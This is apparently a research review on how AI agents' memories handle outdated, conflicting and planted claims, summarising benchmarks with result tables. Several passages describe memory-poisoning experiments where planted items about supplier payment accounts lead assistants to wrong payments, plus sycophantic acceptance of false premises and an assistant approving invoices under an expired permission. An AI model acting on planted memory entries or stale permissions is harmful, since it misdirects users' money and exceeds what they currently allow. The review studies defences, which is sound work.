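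Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured this with six models, each acting as a back-office assistant for 60 simulated sessions. The assistant kept details such as suppliers' payment accounts, and every five sessions its memory merged entries on the same topic and kept the newest value. Each model met 150 planted items. Motwani compared a memory that had no defence with one that showed the model whether each entry came from the user or from outside, and with one whose software also enforced rules about what outside entries could do. The figures show how often a planted item later caused a wrong action:

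| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the variation in the first column comes from how readily each model stored the planted items. Labels were enough for four of the models. When a model could see both an entry from the user and one from outside, and used one of them, it chose the user's in all 990 cases. The labels failed when there was no entry from the user, sometimes because the merging step had followed the recency rule and already replaced it with the newer value.

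The enforced rules give a value's source priority over its date. A value from the user outranks any other, the memory never merges trusted and untrusted entries, and a payment that relies on an outside value needs the user's approval. The few failures with Llama 4 Maverick occurred because the simulated user approved one in ten bad requests.

These rules also make the assistant question true updates from outside, such as a supplier's email announcing a new bank account. With no planted items, the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The assistant typically had to ask once about each outside fact, and then remembered it as the user's own. Labels without enforced rules caused a larger drop for some models, up to 30 points. When the merging step combined the user's own answer with an outside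 entry, it labeled the answer "untrusted", so cautious models kept asking.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Motwani also assumes that outsiders can't write in the user's name or alter the labels. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, a system that labels text by who sent it could treat the stranger's claims as the user's.

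Provenance can't establish that a claim is true, either. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a memory for teams of agents, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, whose origin is still traceable after someone cancels the booking. Each outdated warning in Nakayashiki's test also cited the right record. An agent therefore needs a separate record of what has happened to a claim since its source made it.

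A more limited safeguard is to stop new entries from silently replacing old ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal by the security company Forcepoint, in which the system holds a new entry that contradicts a stored one until the user confirms it. This protects existing facts but doesn't help when the planted claim is the first on its subject, as a third of Motwani's planted items were.

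### Ranking sources and counting reports

An agent can rank its sources and believe the highest-ranked one instead of the newest claim. Language models already do something like this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, with each table attributed to a source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts.

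But when the same social media account's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Two different accounts that agreed had a similar effect if each had its own table. When one table listed both accounts as its sources, however, the models still preferred the government's. They apparently responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their preference for the government's table. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

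This suggests that a memory that keeps every claim could store or display each one only once, with a list of everyone who made it, so that ten copies of a rumour don't fill the prompt. It should also record who was repeating whom.

No ranking of sources suits every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, so a person outranked an institution. The same source can also err in opposite directions on different subjects. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of five personal records, self-reports overstated exercise but understated working hours.

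### Combining the source with the age of a claim

Recency and reliability can be parts of one calculation. As an illustration, suppose the organiser's messages are right 98% of the time and a colleague's are right 70% of the time. The meeting has a 2% chance of moving on any day, and there are only two rooms. The organiser named Room A $t$ days ago, and today a colleague names Room B. Before the colleague's message, the chance that Room A is still right is about

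$$p = 0.98 \times 0.98^{\,t}$$

ignoring rare combinations such as a move to Room B and back. The colleague's message multiplies the odds in favour of Room A by 0.3/0.7:

$$\text{odds of Room A} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7}$$

If the organiser wrote two days ago, the odds are about 7 to 1 for Room A, so the agent should trust the older claim. Room B is more likely from the 17th day after the organiser's message. If the fact had a 20% chance of changing each day, the colleague's claim would become more likely than the organiser's on the second day. For a fact that can't change, such as a birthplace, the organiser's claim would remain more likely however old it was.

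More colleagues reporting Room B would strengthen the case for it only if they had found out separately. Two days after the organiser's message, it would take four independent colleagues to make Room B the better guess. If one of the four had told the other three, all four would count as a single source.

This is why it is attractive to have a separate rule for each kind of fact. A developer could treat a contradiction about a birthplace as a probable mistake, follow the calendar for rooms, use the latest blood pressure reading, and accept the user's latest statement about where they live. Each rule is easy to write and inspect. But the system has to sort facts into the right kind, and a developer rarely knows the percentages that the calculation needs.

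A system can learn them from past cases with known answers, as the trained methods in Yang and colleagues' simulation did. In one trial, giving a language model a few solved examples raised its score by 6.5 points, but it still scored below the best trained method.

### A test of recency against its rivals

Each existing study varies only part of the problem. StaleBench scrambles dates but treats all sources alike, and AuthMem-Bench varies the source but doesn't give the agent two rival claims. A test to determine which rule works best would independently vary when a claim became true, when the agent received it, who made it, and whether others repeated it. Alongside ordinary updates, it would include reports that arrive late, values that change back to earlier ones, passing moods, and planted claims. It would compare current frontier models and small models using the same memory entries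 and the same limit on questions to the user.

The most important missing number is how often the newest claim is wrong in real use. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 new claims that contradict old ones, and 20 of the new claims are wrong. A source check that catches 15 of the wrong claims but also rejects 5% of the true ones would discard 49 good updates, so trusting the newest claim every time would leave the memory more accurate. If 200 were wrong and the check caught the same share, it would stop 150 errors and discard 40 good updates, so using the check would leave the memory more accurate.

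The calculation changes again if the assistant asks the user about suspicious claims instead of rejecting them. In the first case, it would ask 64 questions to prevent 15 errors. That is far too many questions if the claims are about meeting rooms, but asking them is probably worthwhile if the claims are about suppliers' bank accounts.

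## Does a model that notices a conflict act on it?

Many memory tests check whether a model can identify the current value when asked directly. People rarely ask an assistant that question. They ask for a way to get to work or a plan for the week, and expect it to remember whatever is relevant. A model may correctly answer that a user has stopped cycling, yet recommend a cycle route when the user asks for directions. An agent built on such a model would pass a test of conflict detection but still act on outdated claims.

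### Three questions about an injured cyclist

STALE, Chao and colleagues' benchmark for implicit conflicts, includes three questions about every change. It has 400 scenarios, half with same-attribute conflicts and half with propagated ones. Each scenario is a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. One session contains the old fact, a later one contains a message that makes it false, and the other 48 are unrelated.

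In one example, a user talks about how much they love cycling ten miles to the office. Later they complain that a doctor wants their leg in a cast for at least another six weeks. The three questions are:

- **Direct:** Does the user still cycle to the office? The model should answer that they probably don't.
- **False premise:** Since the user enjoys cycling to work every day, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow? The model should point out the injury.
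- **Advice:** The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow morning and asks how best to get there. The model should suggest something like a taxi, although the request mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg.

The model answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't give away another. These are the percentages of correct answers. *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the code repository posted by icedreamc, adds the row for Claude Opus 4.6:

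| | Same attribute: direct | False premise | Advice | Propagated: direct | False premise | Advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
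| Mem0 | 17 | 1 | 22 | 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10 | 0 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 |

The last three rows are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

The scores for each type of conflict come from the same 200 scenarios, so we can calculate the minimum share in which a model passed one question and failed another. Gemini failed the direct question in 8% of same-attribute scenarios and the false-premise question in 70%. So in at least 62% of them, it recognised the change when asked about it but went along with the outdated belief when a question assumed it. For propagated conflicts, the figure is at least 55%.

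The gap between noticing a change and giving good advice is less certain. The grader was strict on advice, and correcting for that would raise Gemini's advice scores to about 85% and 66%, not far below its 92% and 69% on the direct questions. Strict grading can't explain the false-premise scores, because the grader rejected only 1 of the 14 false-premise answers that people accepted.

A model can also act on a conflict that it misses when asked directly. On propagated conflicts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did better at giving advice than at saying whether the old belief still held. A question about cycling may lead a model back to the message about cycling, while a question about getting to a meeting leaves it freer to find the mention of the cast.

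Some of the propagated conflicts also have to be inferred from indirect clues. The instructions for generating them tell a model to plant innocuous clues, as a mystery novelist would. In one scenario, a user who had settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The correct inference is that they no longer live in Portland, though they could also be on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario and removed those that relied on loose associations, but language models wrote the conversations, and real users may give clearer hints.

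### Scores since May 2026

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on all 400 scenarios with its reasoning turned off. Given the whole history, Luna correctly answered 71.5% of the direct questions, 67.5% of the false-premise questions and 70.5% of the advice questions. GPT-5.4 had scored 2% on the false-premise questions, so the problem may be shrinking quickly, though *HEAMS* used its own prompts and a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, and either could explain part of the rise. Luna passed 10.6% of the questions with no memory at all, which suggests how often an answer can pass without any knowledge of the user.

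Memory systems also improved. With Luna answering, Mem0 scored 48.3%, up from 8.3% in the original test, and HippoRAG scored 56.5%. Much of the memory systems' apparent weakness in May was probably due to GPT-4o-mini. None of the memory systems matched the 69.8% that Luna scored overall by reading everything, but that took about 238,000 tokens per question, while Mem0 needed about 3,400.

Claude Sonnet 5 did much worse in another setup. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, gave it excerpts from the history instead of the full text:

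| Claude Sonnet 5 with retrieved excerpts | Direct | False premise | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute | 61.5% | 21.5% | 63.5% |
| Propagated | 29.0% | 12.5% | 49.0% |

The search returned both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, so many of these errors came from missing evidence. Even so, Sonnet 5 shows the same pattern as before. On same-attribute conflicts, it scores about the same for direct questions and advice, but its score drops sharply on false premises.

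*TRACE* measures how often a model answers all three questions about one change correctly, which separate averages don't show. It tests propagated conflicts, recast as updates that a team makes while one agent is away. Under the best of five simpler policies, Gemini 3 Flash answered all three correctly in 59% of cases, Qwen3.5-122B in 18% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Checking each stored claim against later events before the returning agent saw it raised these figures to 84%, 39% and 43%.

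None of these studies includes the strongest models now available, so how often those accept an outdated premise is an open question.

### Evidence that LightMem found but didn't use

A memory system can fail by never finding the new message, or by finding it and not using it. Chao and colleagues examined this in LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested.

When LightMem stored the new evidence, it also recalled the three most similar older entries. These included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged only 3.3% of those outdated entries to need an update. Almost every old belief therefore stayed in the store beside its replacement. This is what happened when the questions arrived and LightMem retrieved 20 entries for each:

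| | Direct | False premise | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence retrieved | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Old entry ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| New entry ranked first | 5.2% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answer despite the new evidence | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

In the first two columns, the search did about equally well on direct and false-premise questions. But when the model had the new evidence, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones. The difference must come mainly from how the model responded to the question.

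One user had lived in Seattle and later mentioned setting up utilities in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model answered that they had moved. But when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed that they still lived in Seattle, the model began with advice about Seattle. The highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth in the results.

Another user had kept two evenings a week free for friends, then started night shifts that left only one. When a request assumed two free evenings, the model mentioned the night shifts but still went along with the assumption. It correctly warned against committing to classes on Tuesdays and Thursdays when the user asked about them, even though the outdated entry again ranked first.

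The diagnosis is weaker evidence about LightMem than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini answered the questions. That model scored 0% on false-premise questions even without a memory system, when it read a shortened history that kept both relevant sessions. A memory system that only retrieves the right entry is unlikely to do well on these questions with such a model.

### What the models attend to

Chao and colleagues also looked inside two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. As a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers gives weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. Several sets of weights, called heads, operate in parallel. The attention that one passage $X$ pays to another passage $Y$ in layer $\ell$ is the total weight that a token in $X$ gives to $Y$, averaged over tokens and heads:

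$$s_\ell(X, Y) = \operatorname*{mean}_{h,\; i \in X} \Big( \sum_{j \in Y} w_{ij}^{h\ell} \Big)$$

Here $w_{ij}^{h\ell}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of that layer. To rule out effects of position, they compared each score with the attention to the neighbouring, irrelevant session.

The question attended clearly to both the old and the new session. The new session hardly attended to the old one, so there was little sign that the models had reconciled the two messages before the question arrived. They then compared correct and incorrect answers using the ratio

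$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(\text{question}, \text{new session})}{s_\ell(\text{question}, \text{old session})}$$

The ratio tended to be higher when the advice was correct, especially in the middle layers. Attention from the question to the new session was lower on propagated conflicts than on same-attribute ones.

This fits the idea that a model gives wrong advice because it attends too much to the old message, but doesn't establish it. An obviously relevant new message may both attract attention and make the question easy, without the attention causing the better answer. Attention weights don't fully determine what a model writes, and the comparison used at most 20 scenarios per group. It also left out false premises, because the models resisted too few of them to compare. A causal test would be to reduce the attention weights on the old session while the model runs and check whether its answers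 improve.

### When a user's memory contradicts the evidence

Models may accept a false premise because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Most research on sycophancy concerns opinions in the current conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether something the user said long ago has the same effect when a memory system retrieves it.

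The first test added a mistaken memory to factual questions, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that matched the mistaken memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The full benchmark has five tasks. Agents have to keep user memories out of factual judgments, apply a preference only where it belongs, follow verified evidence over a conflicting memory, choose the latest of several preferences, and use valid preferences in recommendations. In the third task, for example, a user's favourite laptop shouldn't outrank one with better specifications. These are the percentages of correct answers on that task:

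| What the model received | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue | 0.7% | 59.7% |
| Passages from a plain search | 17.0% | 84.3% |
| Entries from A-Mem | 25.9% | 82.6% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 21.3% | 41.7% |
| Entries from LightMem | 2.3% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek did better with less to read, as long as it still got the evidence. LightMem often failed to supply it. With Qwen3-8B, LightMem retrieved only the conflicting memory in 89% of cases, and all of those answers were wrong.

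But Qwen3-8B also failed when it had the evidence it needed. A-Mem always retrieved both the evidence and the memory, and the model followed the evidence only a quarter of the time. With Mem0, the model was right in 70% of the few cases where it received only the evidence and in 36% of those where it received both.

Telling DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy on this task by 31.6 points when it read the whole dialogue. The same instruction lowered its scores on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 points, because the model then ignored preferences it should have used. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces whatever the memory suggested. The drop could also come from a more familiar form of sycophancy, in which a model abandons correct answers when the user sounds doubtful.

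Calling these errors sycophancy describes the outcome without explaining the cause. The misleading claims all come from the user's history, so the benchmark can't show whether the same claim from a stranger would mislead the model as much. In the equal-size test by Poikarayil and colleagues, models chose outdated statements even though no user had made them and no question assumed they were true. The researchers declined to name a mechanism, but deference to a user is very unlikely to be the only cause.

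### Why a model accepts a false premise

A model could go along with an outdated premise because it hasn't connected two messages that are far apart. This is probably the main problem for GPT-5.4, since it missed most of the changes even when asked directly. But distance can't explain Gemini's drop from 92% to 30%, because the messages were equally far apart for both questions. Removing the distance doesn't solve the problem for every model either. When Sun and He gave GPT-5.4 mini only the relevant sessions, it still answered just 28.3% of the questions correctly.

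The phrase "Since the user cycles every day" in the false-premise question repeats words from the old message, which makes a search more likely to return it. The question also asks for a route, so checking whether the user can cycle isn't part of the task. The repeated words can't explain a difference between this question and the direct one, because the direct question also mentions cycling and led LightMem to the old entry about as often.

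There is good evidence for the second effect. Sun and He had GPT-5.5 list the assumptions behind a question and a draft answer, then check each against memory. The model found the outdated belief in every false-premise case they measured, so a model can catch a false premise when told to look for one. When the question asked for ordinary advice, it found only 38% of the outdated beliefs, because neither the question nor the draft mentions the belief. For example, a draft that suggests leaving home at 8:30 may depend on the user cycling without mentioning a bicycle.

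Deference is harder to assess. STALE phrases its false premises in the third person, as if someone else were asking, which should reduce deference to the user. A model may also have good reason to accept the premise. If a user writes "since I cycle to work every day" six months after breaking a leg, the leg has probably healed, and the request is newer than anything in memory. STALE dates its questions so that the change still applies, but an agent can't assume that it does. It would do better to mention the injury and ask, which models rarely do. In TANGLE, Yang and colleagues found that models describe conflicts better than they ask about them.

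### The cost of checking every premise

If models accept false premises because nobody asked them to check, an agent could check before it replies. Wang and colleagues do this in PACMI for questions that assume something outdated. Sun and He built a more general version, StateAuditor, which checks a finished draft:

1. One pass lists the assumptions in the question and the draft, and compares them with dated excerpts from memory.
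2. A second pass starts from the memory. For each fact that has changed, it asks whether the draft fits the current value, even if the draft doesn't mention that fact.
3. A model proposes specific changes, such as "cycled to work, now has a leg in a cast", and quotes the evidence for each. A program confirms that the quotations are in the memory and that the new one is later.
4. If the draft depends on an outdated fact, another call rewrites it.

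With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of calls, but without step 3, reached 69.2%, so most of the improvement came from checking and rewriting the draft rather than from step 3.

Such checks can also damage good answers. An earlier version of StateAuditor lowered accuracy on 72 LongMemEval questions from 86.1% to 72.2%. The final version rewrote 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly to add a request for confirmation. When Sun and He allowed it to correct only established changes, it rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) states in its full title that weak checking of presuppositions degrades general question answering.

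STALE itself can't reveal this cost, because every scenario contains a real change.

### Separating the explanations

No published experiment varies the speaker, the wording and the distance independently. One could start with scenarios in which a model answers the direct question correctly, so that it has shown it can recognise the change. Researchers would then alter the false-premise request in four ways:

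| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | The user, a colleague or an unsigned note states the premise | The model accepts it more often from the user |
| Wording | The request says "since she cycles", says "if she still cycles", or asks only for a route to work | The model accepts it more often after "since", whoever is asking |
| Distance | The old and new messages are side by side or 150,000 tokens apart | The model accepts it more often when they are far apart |
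| Treating the premise as news | The request comes a day or a year after the injury | The model accepts it more often after a year |

The test should include combinations of these conditions, because the causes may combine. A model might resist a colleague's mistake in a short conversation but give in to the user's mistake in a long one. The test also needs scenarios in which the user still cycles, to count how often a model challenges a true premise. Graders should give credit for answers that mention the injury and still help, such as by suggesting a route for when the cast comes off.

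The remedy depends on the cause. If wording turns out to matter most, an agent could restate each request as a question about what is true now before answering it. If distance matters most, it would help more to store the change next to the old belief in memory. If models accept the old belief mainly because the user stated it, better memory won't be enough, and developers will have to train them to disagree.

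## What happens when an agent acts on an outdated claim

A person who reads a wrong answer may notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent that acts on an outdated claim may send a payment or have a projector delivered to an empty room before anyone notices, and often nobody can tell afterward which memory entry caused the error.

An agent that acts on an outdated claim can do the wrong thing with complete confidence, or use different versions of the same fact at different steps. It can rely on a permission that no longer applies. It can also save its mistake to memory, which can lead to more mistakes later.

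### Acting confidently on an old entry

Suppose an assistant has stored a supplier's address. The supplier then moves and prints the new address on its invoices. When someone asks the assistant to return a faulty machine, it opens the latest invoice to find the order number, but books a courier to the old address from memory. It then reports that the return is arranged, although the invoice it had just read showed the new address.

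Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured this kind of failure in a simple game. A model had to cross an 8×8 grid of ice one step at a time, and stepping into a hole ended the game. Its memory had an entry for each square saying whether it was safe. In one version, Sun and Zhang changed clusters of squares after writing the memory, so that about 9 of the 64 entries were wrong. The prompt also listed the current state of every square, so the model didn't need its memory at all. The table shows how often the model fell into a hole, over 250 games per figure:

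| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Memory after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Before the game, the model audited the memory by comparing each entry with the current grid and dropping those it judged outdated. The audit removed most of the harm for GPT-4o, but no model fell into fewer holes with an audited memory than with no memory.

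GPT-4o's fatal games with the outdated memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, while its successful ones took 14.5, so it was walking straight into holes that the memory recorded as safe. Without a memory, it died less often, partly because it ran out of steps in 43% of games. But it also reached the goal twice as often as with the outdated memory, so running out of steps doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and the outdated memory hurt the three newer ones less.

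The audit also depends on the model reading its surroundings correctly. When Sun and Zhang gave GLM-5.1 the current grid as a picture, it flagged 4.5% of the entries that wrongly listed a hole as safe and 5.0% of the correct entries. It never expressed doubt in its explanations.

Coding agents make similar mistakes. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) took 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, and gave agents one of five memory systems to use on them. It traced 115 failures to the memory. The agents tended to treat an earlier fix as the solution instead of checking whether it suited the current task. Sometimes they kept following it after new evidence contradicted it, though this was the least common of four failure types.

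Deleting a bad memory record doesn't always correct an agent's behavior. *StateWise* (2026) changed a single record in each of 150 cases, which was enough to make agents fail tasks and act unsafely. Removing the changed record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed. For example, an assistant that deletes a supplier's old address still has to find the new one.

### When the agent does worse than it would with no memory

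An agent that follows an outdated entry may never produce the evidence that would correct it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, showed this with a simulated agent that repeatedly chose a tool for a task, while a hidden rule determined which tool would work. Each run had 160 tasks in four equal phases. The rule was stable at first, changed slightly, reversed, and then returned to normal. A second version used real data files and software libraries. These are the success rates during the reversal, over 50 runs:

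| Memory | Simulated tasks | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every entry | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last write wins | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Overwriting did no better than keeping everything because this version of last-write-wins recorded only successes. After the reversal, the remembered tool kept failing, so there was rarely a new success to overwrite the old one.

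TEPA, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, also learns from failures. For each entry it counts the later outcomes that support it, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates how reliable the entry is now:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

TEPA revokes an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. Under that rule alone, an entry with ten successes would need 25 failures before it was revoked, so TEPA also revokes an entry if fewer than about a third of its recent outcomes were successes, once there are at least three. TEPA archives revoked entries and can restore them based on later evidence. Without revocation, the success rate during the reversal fell to 21.1%.

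Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which a memory does net harm. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated value, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from entries that are still true. The memory does net harm when

$$\xi \eta > b$$

For example, an agent that retrieves outdated values in 40% of tasks and follows them half the time loses 20 points of accuracy. Its memory still improves accuracy overall if the good entries add more than 20 points.

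A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in these tests by following whatever the memory contained. The 21% therefore shows what an uncritical agent would do, and a capable model might abandon a tool after two failures. The reversal is also only a quarter of each run. TEPA led the keep-everything memory by 16.7 points over all four phases, which implies that TEPA was about 2 points worse in the other three.

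TEPA also relies on labels showing which entries are about the same thing. When 20% of those labels were wrong, its success rate fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. In a separate test on changing user preferences, an agent that kept every entry succeeded 13.8% of the time during the reversal, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. A version of TEPA that tested new entries before relying on them did about as well overall as the agent with no memory, probably because the user's latest feedback already contained the answer.

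### Acting on different versions at different steps

On Thursday morning, an assistant ordering video equipment for the planning meeting retrieves the entry that gives Room A. An hour later, when it sends directions to the guests, its search ranks the entry for Room B first. Both tasks finish without an error message, and the guests sit in a room with no equipment. If the assistant had used Room A both times, the guests and the equipment would at least have been in the same place.

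Small differences between steps can cause such a switch. In Murshed's tests, reordering the same search results could change a model's answer. An agent may also retrieve the current value and not use it. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, the retrieved entries included the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Xiang and colleagues also describe answers that mix the two versions, acknowledging a user's new preference while the outdated one still influences the recommendation.

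Robots are especially vulnerable to outdated claims because objects move while they work. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at tasks such as finding and placing household objects. The model had the full history in its prompt. In tasks where it had to keep track of changes, most failures occurred because it acted against that history, for example by going to an object's old location. Mistakes in carrying out the chosen action were uncommon.

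Ding, Wang and colleagues, in *MemCompiler*, criticize the usual practice of loading a robot's memory once, at the start of a task, because the notes gradually stop matching the situation. Weaker models can then do worse than with no memory. Their system instead selects from memory again as the situation changes.

Persistent memory sometimes reduces these errors. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changed some of the commands that agents used and counted how often they called one that no longer worked. Adding persistent memory cut these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memory helps when it records the change, but it can make an agent keep repeating its mistake if it preserves the old commands.

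### Obeying an old permission

A manager going on leave tells her AI assistant that it may approve a contractor's invoices under $500. She returns two weeks later and doesn't mention the arrangement. Two months after that, the assistant approves another invoice and cites her instruction.

The entry accurately records what she said, and no later message contradicts it, so neither detecting conflicts nor preferring newer claims would help. The permission applied only while she was away, and the assistant may not have stored that condition with it.

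*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) lists acting on an outdated claim among 36 ways that memory can lead an agent into unsafe behaviour. In its example, a user accepted an app's privacy policy when signing up, and the company has since updated it. The assistant replies that the original acceptance typically covers the new version.

Old prohibitions persist in the same way, like the withdrawn warning in Nakayashiki's study. An old prohibition usually makes the agent miss an opportunity. An old permission is often more dangerous, because it lets the agent do something that nobody currently wants. A developer can reduce the risk by storing each permission with its purpose and an end date, and by making the agent ask again before a high-stakes action if either is missing.

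### Writing the mistake back to memory

When an agent acts on an outdated claim, the record of its action can later look like evidence for that claim. For example, an assistant that delivers a projector to Room A by mistake may add an accurate note: "Delivered projector to Room A for the planning meeting." A week later, a search for the meeting's room returns three entries that mention Room A (the original entry, the booking and the delivery note) and one for Room B. The delivery note is also the newest of the four.

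Agents tend to repeat what they find in such records. *Experience Rot* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents with a memory of past tasks produced similar outputs whenever a new task resembled an old one, so errors in the memory spread to new tasks. Doyle's truth maintenance system would not have let a belief support itself in this way. An assistant could similarly link each stored action to the entry it relied on, and not count the action as further evidence for that entry.

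Xie and colleagues tested how errors build up. Their memories mixed correct entries with misleading ones, such as a remedy without its safety warning. Nine models each answered 108 series of questions on subjects like health and finance, and carried out 83 series of office-style workflows. Each series had three rounds, and the system stored the model's response after every round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. These are the average shares of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model:

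| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

The rise in the third row is probably due to harder later rounds rather than an agent learning from its own mistakes. Two models also did the workflows with no memory, and their unsafe responses rose just as much, from 78% to 89% for one and from 77% to 88% for the other. A better measure is the difference between runs with and without feedback in the third round, which is about 10 points for questions and 6 for workflows.

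Memory affected safety mainly on the questions. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27% of them unsafely without memory and 67% with it. Giving it web search and a tool to correct its memories lowered that to 19%. For workflows, the correction tool alone lowered the unsafe rate only from 75% to 54%. These results are evidence about how errors spread, not how often outdated claims cause them, because the misleading entries were not outdated facts.

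### Lessons that get worse with each rewrite

An agent can also damage a true memory by rewriting it. Many agents turn their past attempts into general lessons and revise them after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids.

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of the puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those 19, revising its notes after each puzzle. By the tenth pass, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

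That fall from 100% is steeper than the typical effect. In ten repeated runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles, all of which the model could sometimes solve, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes. Newer models also declined, even when a coding agent had full control over its notes:

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
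| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best point in any noisy series is partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates the decline. It is safer to compare the first and last columns, which show that Claude Sonnet 5 still gained from its memory, GLM 5.2 neither gained nor lost, and the other two lost.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. Its accuracy was 43.2% when it rewrote entries in place, 64.0% when it added and deleted entries without editing them, and 76.6% when it kept the original attempts instead of lessons. Rewriting tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and removing that routine raised the success rate.

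The facts had not changed in these tests, so a check for outdated entries would have found no problem. Keeping the original records lets an agent recover information that a rewrite lost.

### The Amazon incident

In March 2026, Amazon confirmed that outdated information had contributed to a problem with its retail site. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that none of its recent incidents involved AI-written code. It blames user error and says its systems let the error have a wider effect than it should have.

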